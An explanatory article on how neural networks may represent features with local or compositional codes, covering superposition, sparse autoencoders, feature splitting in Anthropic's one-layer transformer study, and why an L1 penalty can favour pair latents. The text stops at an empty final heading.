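# Local and compositional codes in neural networks, and how to tell which one a model uses

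## What are local and compositional codes?

A neural network that recognises a red triangle can represent it with a local code or a compositional code. In a local code, the combination "red triangle" has its own unit, or its own direction in the network's internal activity, and so does every other pairing, such as "red square" or "blue triangle". In a compositional code, there is one direction for "red" and one for "triangle", and the network adds them when both are present. The distinction is an old one in neuroscience and in connectionism, the school of psychology that models the mind with networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers, who study a trained network's internals to work out what it computes, have returned to it because a common tool for reading language models often finds units for combinations, such as the word "the" in physics text.

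### Activations, features and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and outputs the result, called its activation. For each input, a layer of d neurons produces d activations, which form a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. Researchers tend to study the vector of a single layer because, in a feedforward network, it fully determines what the later layers compute, as Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*.

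A feature is a property that the model represents, such as redness in an image or plurality in a word. In the simplest case, one neuron represents only that feature, and its activation shows how strongly the feature is present. Each neuron is one axis of the activation space, so such a feature lies along an axis, but features can lie along any direction. Language models represent words as vectors called word embeddings. Gender and royalty seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

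Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the same idea as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where x is the activation vector, each vᵢ is a direction of unit length and each aᵢ is the strength of one feature. If the directions all lie at right angles, the inner product of x with vᵢ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) gives back aᵢ exactly. If they lie nearly at right angles, it gives back aᵢ approximately.

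Only the step from features to activations is linear here. Recognising a triangle from pixels may take any amount of nonlinear computation. Elhage and colleagues caution that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A local code and a compositional code can both be linear, but the features are colour-shape pairs in a local code and individual colours and shapes in a compositional one.

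To check whether a layer carries information about a property, researchers often fit a linear probe. They collect activations x for inputs with and without the property, such as red and non-red things, and look for a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive when the property is present and negative otherwise. A successful probe shows that a later layer could detect the property with one weighted sum, but not that the model has a separate direction for the property, since a probe for "red" also succeeds on a local code.

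### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In the classic definition, from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986), a local representation uses one computing element for each entity. They wrote that this is attractive because the structure of the network then mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains. The many schemes without this one-to-one match were called "distributed".

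In *Local vs. Distributed Coding* (1989), the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used a set of coloured shapes to distinguish four codes. In Elhage and colleagues' version, there are sixteen possible stimuli, four shapes in each of four colours, and each unit is either on or off.

His local code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, such as a red triangle or a red square. Each stimulus turns on exactly one unit.

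The semi-local code has four units for colour and four for shape. A red triangle turns on the "red" unit and the "triangle" unit, so eight units can represent all sixteen combinations. This is the compositional code in its simplest form. The difference in size grows with the number of values, because a local code needs one unit for every combination of colour and shape, while a compositional code needs only one for each colour and one for each shape. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, a local code needs 10,000 units and a compositional code needs 200.

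In the semi-distributed code, colours and shapes still have separate groups of units, but no colour has a unit to itself. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on Thorpe's example by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives two of the entries, in which units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Three units are enough for four colours if, for instance, red is B with C, blue is A with C, and yellow is all three. Units D, E and F can represent the shapes in the same way, for a total of six units.

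The highly distributed code needs only four units, because four binary units have 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, one for each stimulus. A red triangle might be 0110 and a red square 1011. No unit represents a colour or a shape. Each unit is on for half of the stimuli, and identifying a stimulus requires all four units.

### One line or two dimensions

Thorpe's names suggest a scale from local to distributed. Along it, the number of units falls from sixteen to four, and the number that a stimulus turns on tends to rise. But the number of active units doesn't reliably show which code a network uses. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, describe a network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet, so that one letter turns on one unit and two letters turn on two. Judged by the count, the code is local for one letter and distributed for two,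 although the network hasn't changed. A local network may also have several copies of the same unit, in which case one stimulus turns on several units. For that reason, *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns through STDP* (2018) bases the distinction on how many stimuli a neuron responds to, rather than how many neurons respond to a stimulus.

That criterion handles the copies, but it still doesn't clearly separate the semi-local code from the highly distributed one, since the "red" unit comes on for four of the sixteen stimuli and a unit of the highly distributed code for eight. Olah argues that the two codes differ in kind, because the word "distributed" covers two separate strategies. In composition, the network represents a stimulus by combining independent features, here a colour and a shape. In superposition, the network stores more features than it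 has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction a year earlier, under the names decomposability and superposition. Thorpe's four codes then form a two-by-two grid, according to whether each code uses composition and whether it uses superposition.

| Code | Units for 16 stimuli | Units on for one stimulus | Features | Composition | Superposition |
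|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | colour–shape pairs | no | no |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | colours and shapes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | 6, with the assignment above | 4 to 6 | colours and shapes | yes | yes |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | colour–shape pairs | no | yes |

A single scale hides the column of features. The highly distributed code represents the same pairs as the local code, but uses as few units as possible.

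Olah also argues, by counting patterns, that composition and superposition compete. A layer of m binary units has 2ᵐ possible patterns, a number Olah calls the volume and writes loosely as exp(m). If the network has to represent n features that can appear in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. Four units can therefore hold at most four such features. If exactly one item is present at a time, N items need only N patterns, so N can be as high as 2ᵐ, which is sixteen for four units. The network can use its volume for combinations of a few features or for many mutually exclusive items, but using more for one leaves less for the other. The exclusive items also have the drawback that a later layer needs a nonlinear step to retrieve them.

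### How sparsity lets the two mix

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Features are usually sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and many of them exclude each other. In Thorpe's example, the eight units of the semi-local code have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, but only sixteen occur if every stimulus has exactly one colour and one shape. Olah calls the other 240 (such as red, green and blue all at once with no shape) holes in the space of combinations. A network can use these holes to store something else, or it can use fewer units. The semi-distributed code uses six units instead of eight. It still composes colour with shape, but the patterns for different colours overlap, and so do the patterns for different shapes.

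In a real network activations are continuous, and superposition takes the form of directions that are almost at right angles. The inner product with vᵢ then returns the strength of feature i plus a little of every other feature that is on:

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩, where the sum runs over all j other than i

The extra sum is interference. It has few terms when few features are active at once. If the sum is small, the network can filter it out with a slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

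Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such solutions. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature had a set probability of being zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, weighting errors on more important features more heavily. In one set-up, the network compressed twenty features into five dimensions. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in opposed pairs, where one feature's vector is the negative of the other's, and then in more intricate arrangements.

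The number of features that fit in m dimensions depends on how sparsity is defined. Compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, gives a lower bound on m. It has to grow at least in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the largest number of features on at once. Olah notes that if k stays fixed, the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with m. If each feature instead has a fixed probability of being on, k grows along with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the bound then allows the number of features to grow only linearly with m, though the multiplier is higher the less often features are on.

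### Directions, not neurons

Thorpe's units make the two codes easy to picture, but the definitions need only directions. Write h(c, s) for the activation vector that a shape s of colour c produces. In a local code

h(c, s) = p₍c,s₎

with a separate direction p for every pair. In a compositional code

h(c, s) = u₍c₎ + w₍s₎

with one direction u for each colour and one direction w for each shape. A change from triangle to square then adds the same vector whatever the colour, which need not happen in a local code. The plain sum has a limit, too: it does not record what belongs with what. A red triangle beside a blue square yields the same four features as a blue triangle beside a red square, much as, in an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a duck perched on a capybara yields the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

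A local code stays local when its space is rotated. The rotation turns the sixteen neurons into sixteen perpendicular directions, each of which may run across all the neurons. There may no longer be a neuron selective for red triangles, but each pair still has its own direction. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before. Many layers of real networks can be rotated this way. Elhage and colleagues say that these layers lack a privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out the individual neurons. Olah treats such a rotation as a third, trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside.

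A local code can also be in superposition, if the directions for the pairs overlap. Thorpe's highly distributed code is therefore local under this definition, as is his local code, because the features of both are pairs. His semi-local and semi-distributed codes are both compositional.

Whether a network uses a local or a compositional code is thus a separate question from the older one about "grandmother cells", neurons that respond selectively to one person or object in whatever view it appears. Thorpe's *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* describes that older question as a long-running debate about how much one can read out from the responses of individual neurons. A network with no selective neurons may use either code.

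### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and there may be more of them than neurons, an inspection of the neurons one by one will miss many of them. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

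Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, as the units of the autoencoder are usually known, and there are typically many more latents than x has dimensions. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Here c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of unit length, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Apart from the constant, the formula has the same form as the linear picture of the model's activations, and researchers hope the dᵢ will match the model's feature directions vᵢ. Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable method of this kind to succeed in an idealised case, where the vᵢ are random directions and each feature is active rarely and independently of the others. Outside that case, a latent (a unit of the tool) may not match a feature (a property the model represents).

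Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the latent activations, and multiplying it by λ gives the L1 penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct x from a dense mixture of meaningless latents. The penalty pushes a latent to zero when it contributes too little to the reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid nearly all of the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to compensate.

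L1 is a stand-in for L0, the number of latents active on an input. L0 measures sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps along a slope, cannot minimise it. The two measures can disagree. For example, one latent at strength 10 has the same L1 as two latents at strength 5, but an L0 of one instead of two. Newer autoencoders act on L0 directly. TopK versions hold L0 at k by keeping only the k largest latents on each input and setting the others to zero, and JumpReLU versions penalise L0 and train with approximate gradients.

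## Why did the question arise for language models?

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried to break the activity of a small language model into parts that a person could understand. Individual neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders produced much clearer units, but a great many of these represented combinations of a word and its context. This surprised the team and led them to ask whether the model really used a local code.

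### The model and the autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each step. The team used a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, with only one layer. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons then processes each position separately. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

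Such a small model takes little compute to train and is unusually easy to check. The path from the MLP to the output is nearly linear, so researchers can calculate how much any direction in the MLP's activations raises or lowers the score, or logit, of every possible next token.

The team trained the autoencoders, which had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, on about 8 billion MLP activation vectors. The smallest dictionary had 512 latents, as many as the MLP has neurons, and the largest had 131,072. In the main series of six dictionaries, the team increased the number of latents while keeping the penalty weight λ fixed.

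Many of the latents had a clear meaning. One fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated it. When a team member rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, the median score was 12 out of 14 for the latents and 0 for the neurons.

### Latents for a token in a context

The Arabic latent responds to a kind of text, while other latents responded to a particular token only in a particular kind of text. These token-in-context latents included one for "the" in mathematical prose and one for the opening angle bracket in HTML. They are pair latents because each fires only for a combination of two properties. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. The team found the same pattern for other common words, such as "a" and "of", and for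 punctuation marks such as full stops.

A separate latent for each context makes sense for some tokens. The token "die" is a definite article in German, while in English it refers to death or dice, so the two uses share little except their spelling. But "the" has much the same function in physics as in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to represent it with one feature for the word and another for the subject.

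An MLP is well suited to detecting conjunctions. A ReLU neuron can stay at zero for the token "the" alone and for a physics context alone, and activate when both are present. This makes it less surprising to find many token-in-context latents, but it only shows that the layer could compute such features.

The number of latents matters to anyone trying to interpret the model, because a list of every common token in every context soon becomes very long. The team suggest it may be possible to treat these latents as a two-dimensional family, indexed by token and context. This would shorten the description whether the model uses a local or a compositional code.

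### Feature splitting

The smaller dictionaries often had latents that responded to a context regardless of the token, or to a token in any context. In larger dictionaries, narrower latents replaced these, and many responded only to a specific token in a specific context. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Their simplest case is base64, a format for writing arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

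Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raised the logits of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gave much lower logits to further digits. The team traced this to how the text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so if a token is a single digit, the next one is unlikely to start with a digit. The third latent fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. This pattern was not obvious until the team noticed that the latent responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The narrower latents followed real differences between the strings, including a difference that helps predict the next token.

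Something similar happened with "the". The smallest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing. One fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, and also on other words that often precede a noun, such as "this" and "special". The dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower versions of this latent for particular subjects, and these favoured different next words.

| Latent for "the" in | Latents in the dictionary | Next words it favours |
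|---|---|---|
| mathematical prose in general | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Some latents merged as others split, so a latent in a larger dictionary could cover parts of several broader latents from a smaller one. As a result, the splits did not form a neat tree.

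The differences in next words are informative because the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the MLP's activations and has no access to the model's predictions. Any sensible effects its latents have on the output therefore come from the model. But these effects don't show that the model uses a local code. Suppose the model has one direction for "the" and another for field theory, and a latent has learned their sum. Because the path to the output is nearly linear, the latent's effect on the logits will be roughly the sum of the two directions' effects. It will raise the logits of nouns and of field-theory words, and the logit of "Lagrangian", which is both, will be among those it raises most.

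Bricken and colleagues took splitting as a sign of finer features in the model. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an idealised set of features, many of them close together in clusters, and that a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent. Related latents did have directions at small angles to one another, which supports the conjecture. But a compositional code could produce the same clusters, since all the pair latents for "the" would share the direction for "the".

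They also applied the conjecture to another puzzle. The small dictionaries had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" that begins words like "Pattern". The model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using the MLP, so there seemed to be no reason for the MLP to represent it. In the larger dictionaries, this latent split into many for "P" in different contexts, and the team concluded that the model had never had a single feature for the letter. This suggests that the MLP does something with combinations of token and context. It is weaker evidence that each combination has its own direction, because the broad latent could be the correct one and the narrow ones a product of the tool.

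Later researchers have argued that splitting is, at least in some cases, an artefact of training for sparsity. The 2023 experiments kept the penalty weight λ fixed, so a heavier penalty did not cause the splits. But every dictionary in the series was trained with the penalty, and a larger dictionary has more room for any narrow latents that the penalty favours.

### Two hypotheses

To state the problem precisely, the team borrowed the terms local and compositional from Olah's note on Thorpe's coloured shapes. A token takes the place of the colour and a context the place of the shape. They then gave two hypotheses, which also appear in Bricken (2025), *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study:

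- The transformer uses a compositional code, but a quirk of the dictionary learning produces latents for a local one.
- The transformer really does use a local code, at least in part, and the dictionary represents it correctly.

In the notation used earlier for colours and shapes, the activation for "the" in physics would be

h(the, physics) = u₍the₎ + w₍physics₎

under the first hypothesis, and the latent's direction would lie close to this sum. Under the second, the activation would be a separate direction, p₍the, physics₎, and the latent would match it. The words "at least in part" leave room for a mixture, in which the model has general directions for "the" and for physics and adds something extra for certain pairs.

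A list of latents cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in each case there may be a latent that fires on "the" in physics text, helps reconstruct the activation, and raises the logits of physics nouns. The possibilities differ in whether the model also has a direction for "the" that it uses in every subject.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that if the first hypothesis holds, a better method might find a more compositional set of features in the same transformer. They remarked briefly that the L1 penalty might cause the error by pushing the autoencoder too far towards sparsity, since local codes are sparser than compositional ones, but they did not test this. They thought the second hypothesis probably holds to some extent, because a model with a separate direction for a pair can make sharper predictions than one that adds two general effects.

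Another of their experiments offers at most inconclusive support for the second hypothesis. They trained a second transformer of the same design from a different random start, and ran a matching autoencoder on it. For each latent of the first model, they found the latent of the second whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in a similar way. They took this as a sign that the latents are more than artefacts of dictionary learning, but added that the method could consistently produce the same artefact. For example, a bias due to the L1 penalty could appear in both autoencoders, because both had the same penalty.

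### The control with shuffled weights

Another, more basic worry was that the latents might describe the text and have little to do with what the model had learned. Tokens occur in regular patterns, and even an untrained network's activations preserve some of these patterns, so an autoencoder might find latents that look meaningful in a model that has learned nothing.

To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the trained transformer. This kept the same weight values but removed any structure from training. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

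Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. The team found no sensible interpretation for these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

Automated scores were less clear. The team had Claude write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use it to predict the latent's activations on other text. The shuffled model's median latent scored higher than the trained model's, because the shuffled model had many single-token latents, which are very easy to explain. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Human ratings also favoured the trained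 model, partly because they considered the latents' effects on the next token, which make no sense in a shuffled model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Trained and random models often had similar automated scores, especially in the larger sizes. As in the 2023 study, they differed in what their latents responded to. Latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. An easily explained latent is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that even autoencoders with some parts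 frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The shuffled-weights control makes it unlikely that the token-in-context latents come from the statistics of the text alone. But it cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, because both are about structure that the model learned in training, and shuffling the weights destroys that structure. The pair latents would disappear whether the model had learned one direction for "the" and another for physics, or a single direction for the pair. An autoencoder trained on the intact model could still have produced the pair latents by merging two directions that the model keeps separate.

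## Why would an L1 penalty favour a local code?

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the L1 penalty pushes an autoencoder towards a local code, and Till (2024) developed this suspicion into an argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. If an autoencoder has a latent for a common combination, it can switch on that one latent instead of two, so training may produce such latents even if the model keeps the parts separate. We can use simple geometry to calculate how much this reduces the L1 penalty.

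### The cost of one red triangle

Suppose the model uses a compositional code, where "red" has the direction u and "triangle" has the direction w, and u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for a red triangle is x = u + w. This is the diagonal of a unit square, so its length is √2, or about 1.41.

A dictionary with the model's own two directions rebuilds x by setting the "red" latent to 1 and the "triangle" latent to 1. L1 is then 2, and so is L0. Now add the diagonal to the dictionary, scaled to unit length:

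d = (u + w)/√2

A single latent with this direction can reconstruct x at a strength of √2. This lowers L1 from 2 to 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1. Both solutions reconstruct x perfectly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is 0.59λ lower with the pair latent, even though we assumed that the model has no feature for red triangles.

The saving depends on the angle between the parts. If the inner product of u and w is s, their sum has length √(2 + 2s). At s = 0.5, that is 1.73, and the pair latent saves only 0.27λ. But features in superposition tend to be nearly perpendicular, so 0.59λ is a reasonable estimate. The saving also grows with the number of parts, since k perpendicular parts of strength 1 incur a penalty of kλ when each has its own latent and λ√k when they share one.

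### The general bound

The same reasoning applies to any activation. Measure x from the decoder's constant vector, and suppose the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly as z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the lengths of the vectors added together:

‖x‖ = ‖z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ‖ ≤ z₁ + … + zₙ

The right-hand side is L1, because every dᵢ has length 1 and no zᵢ is negative. The L1 of an exact reconstruction is therefore at least the length of x. The two are equal exactly when every active latent points the same way as x, so a single aligned latent reaches the minimum.

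The model's features do not appear in this bound. If the dictionary can be arbitrarily large, the penalty is lowest when every distinct direction among the activations has its own latent, whether the model uses a local or a compositional code. A commenter on Till's post described the limiting case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents and data could have perfect reconstruction and the best possible L0 and L1 but lose all the structure in the data.

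In practice the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, because the penalty also shrinks them. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* works out the simplest case. If a feature has strength g and its latent has strength z, the loss is

(g − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = g − λ/2. The latent falls short by the same amount however strong the feature is, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. The effect was easy to see in autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m. On average, their reconstructions were less than 90% as long as the original activations in every layer but the last.

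Shrinkage makes little difference to the argument. At the best z, the loss for an activation of length g is λg − λ²/4, and the triangle inequality again shows that no lower loss is possible. For the red triangle, the pair latent gives a loss of 1.41λ − λ²/4, while the two single latents give 2λ − λ²/2. The pair latent is still better by 0.586λ − λ²/4, which is positive for every λ at which the single latents are still active.

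### How an encoder detects a pair

So far, the argument has compared ideal activations. A real encoder has to compute them from x, with one weighted sum, one bias and one ReLU for each latent. That is enough to detect the pair:

z(pair) = ReLU(√2(u·x + w·x − 1))

The sum u·x + w·x is 1 for red alone or triangle alone, and the bias cancels it. The sum is 2 for a red triangle, which leaves the required activation of √2.

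The single latents must also switch off when the pair latent comes on. Otherwise, as Till points out, three latents would be active instead of one and there would be no gain in sparsity. They can do this with inhibitory weights, which are negative weights on the other part:

z(red) = ReLU(u·x − w·x)

z(triangle) = ReLU(w·x − u·x)

| Input | "Red" latent | "Triangle" latent | Pair latent |
|---|---|---|---|
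| Red, no triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle, not red | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red triangle | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

One reader of the post doubted that suitable biases existed, and another gave a worked example with the same three encoder directions. The method works for any number of colours and shapes if all their directions are perpendicular. For example, a red square scores 1 for red and 0 for triangle, so it reaches but does not exceed the threshold of the "red triangle" latent, which stays at zero.

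The "red" latent now detects u − w but writes u, which is 45 degrees away, so the argument needs an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder weights can differ. Bricken and colleagues allowed this and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that were further apart, which kept one latent from responding to another's input. The three base64 latents were an example. Neel Nanda, who replicated part of the study, reported in a comment published with it that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5. Trained autoencoders therefore do learn different encoder and decoder weights, as pair latents require, but separating overlapping features would also require this.

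As a side effect, the "red" latent doesn't fire on red triangles, so it would be a mistake to read it as a detector of all red things. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes such gaps as feature absorption. In one of its examples, a latent for numerical quantities stops firing on dates and percentages once these have their own latents.

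The limiting case, with a latent for every direction, is harder for a one-layer encoder. Till doubted that such an encoder could keep a latent from firing on neighbouring directions unless all inputs had the same length. An input at 60 degrees to a latent's encoder direction has the same inner product with that direction as an input half as long that points along it, so no threshold can separate the two. A real autoencoder therefore cannot always get as low as the bound from the triangle inequality.

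### When the parts vary in strength

The pair latent worked perfectly because red and triangle had equal strengths. Suppose instead that x = au + bw, with a greater than b. The pair latent can supply b of each part, at a cost of √2b, and the "red" latent can add the missing a − b. The total is

√2b + (a − b) = a + 0.41b

compared with a + b for the two single latents. L1 still favours using the pair latent, but L0 is 2 either way. With a = 2 and b = 1, for instance, L1 falls from 3 to 2.41 while the number of active latents stays the same.

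L1 and L0 differ here, which matters for the newer autoencoders that control L0 directly. If two parts always occur in the same proportion, L0 also favours merging them, because one active latent can replace two. Martin-Linares and Ling likewise argue that a "red triangle" latent reduces the number of active latents when colour and shape often occur together. If the proportion varies freely, a pair latent plus a single latent is no sparser by L0 than two single latents. Replacing L1 with L0 would therefore remove some, but not all, of the pressure towards pair latents.

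Under L1, a pair latent is enough on its own only if the two strengths, a and b, stay in quite a steady proportion. At the lowest loss, the "red" latent stays off only if a − b is no more than 0.29λ. With λ = 0.1, the strengths can differ by only about 0.03.

Till expects larger dictionaries to handle uneven proportions by adding more combination latents, each for a different mixture of the same two parts. A latent pointing exactly along 2u + w would reconstruct that activation with an L1 penalty of √5, or about 2.24, instead of 2.41. This is a small reduction compared with that from the first combination latent, and each further mixture of the same parts would reduce the penalty by less.

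The encoder may also prevent a pair latent from reducing the L1 penalty as much as the formula suggests. To reach a penalty of a + 0.41b for all values of a and b, the pair latent's activation would have to depend only on the smaller of the two strengths, rising with b and then levelling off once b passes a. A ReLU applied to a weighted sum cannot level off in this way, so a trained autoencoder could only approximate the ideal activations.

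### When latents are scarce

A real dictionary has a limited number of latents, so using one for a pair of features leaves one fewer for everything else. Till's main example has three perpendicular features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent, but training might instead produce latents for feature 1, feature 2 and their combination, and leave out feature 3. Someone inspecting the dictionary would find a plausible latent that does not match any feature, and would have no sign that feature 3 was missing.

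Till described this trade-off in words, but the losses above put numbers on it. Let p be the share of inputs on which features 1 and 2 occur together, and q the share on which feature 3 occurs, all with strength 1. A pair latent reduces the loss by 0.586λ − λ²/4 each time the pair occurs. Without a latent for feature 3, the autoencoder misses it completely, at a squared error of 1. With one, the loss is λ − λ²/4, so that latent saves 1 − λ + λ²/4, which equals (1 − λ/2)². The spare latent lowers the average loss more as a pair latent if

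p(0.586λ − λ²/4) > q(1 − λ/2)²

At λ = 0.1, the pair latent lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the pair occurs, and the latent for feature 3 lowers it by 0.90 each time feature 3 occurs. The pair latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as feature 3.

| λ | Saved per pair | Saved per lone feature | How many times as common the pair must be |
|---|---|---|---|
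| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 0.99 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.90 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

A factor of 16 is not large for language, where a common word can be thousands of times as frequent as a rare topic. At λ = 1, the pair is favoured even if it is somewhat rarer than the lone feature.

These values of λ are for features of strength 1 and a squared error summed over all dimensions. For features of strength g, the relevant number is λ/g, so the pressure to merge is greater for weak features. Many published autoencoders average the squared error over the dimensions, as Bricken and colleagues did, but sum the L1 penalty over the latents. Multiplying the penalty weight by the number of dimensions then makes it comparable with the table. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* used a weight of 0.002 with 512 dimensions, which corresponds to a λ of about 1, so even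 a small coefficient can create strong pressure to merge.

Lowering λ weakens the incentive to form pair latents but does not remove it. When λ is small, a pair must occur roughly 1.7/λ times as often as the lone feature to take priority for a latent. But a pair latent still lowers the loss at any positive λ, so latents left over after the single features have theirs would go to pairs. Till makes a related objection that a low penalty also weakens the pressure for each latent to match one feature, so the autoencoder may learn uninterpretable mixtures instead. No value of λ is sure to prevent both pair latents and these mixtures.

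A larger dictionary would have room for feature 3, but also for more combinations. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts, so latents with only slightly different meanings could soon fill the extra space. For example, Till suggests that if the proportions of features 1 and 2 vary, a fourth latent might represent a second mixture of them instead of feature 3. This is possible only if feature 3 is rarer than in the first comparison. At λ = 0.1, with pair and single latents already in place, inputs of the form 2u + w would have to be about 52 times as common as feature 3.

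Scarce data also limits which pairs get their own latents. Wattenberg and Viégas note that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an autoencoder to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. The penalty should thus produce a mixed dictionary, with pair latents for frequent combinations and single latents for parts that occur mostly in rare combinations.

### Feature splitting as an artefact

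Till used the argument to reinterpret feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had thought the narrow latents were closer to the model's real features. In Till's account, the broad features are the real ones, and a larger dictionary just has room for more combinations of them.

Suppose a model has separate, perpendicular features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, all active at strength 1 on the word "the" in a topology text. With one latent for each feature, the L1 penalty is 3. A small dictionary might have a single latent for "the" in mathematical prose, a combination that occurs often because it covers many subjects. With that latent and one for topology, the penalty is 1.41 + 1 = 2.41. A larger dictionary has room for a latent that combines all three properties, which reduces the penalty to 1.73. The broad latent would seem to split into narrower ones for topology,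 algebra and other subjects, although the model had not changed.

The account also explains why a dictionary might have no general latent for "the". The word always occurs in some context, so once pair latents cover most of those contexts, a latent for the word alone adds little.

This explanation also predicts that latents' directions will cluster. If two pair latents share "the" and have perpendicular contexts, the cosine similarity of their directions is 0.5. A commenter on Till's post compared the dictionary directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with random directions. The autoencoder's directions had much closer neighbours, even when comparing each latent's hundredth-nearest neighbour. But Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also predicts such clusters, so they do not show which account is right.

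Till's argument shows more about what the L1 penalty rewards than about which code the model uses, because the penalty would reward the same latents under either code. To tell the two codes apart, Till proposed retraining autoencoders with an extra penalty on directions that are not perpendicular, and others have trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features.

### Counting bits instead of activity

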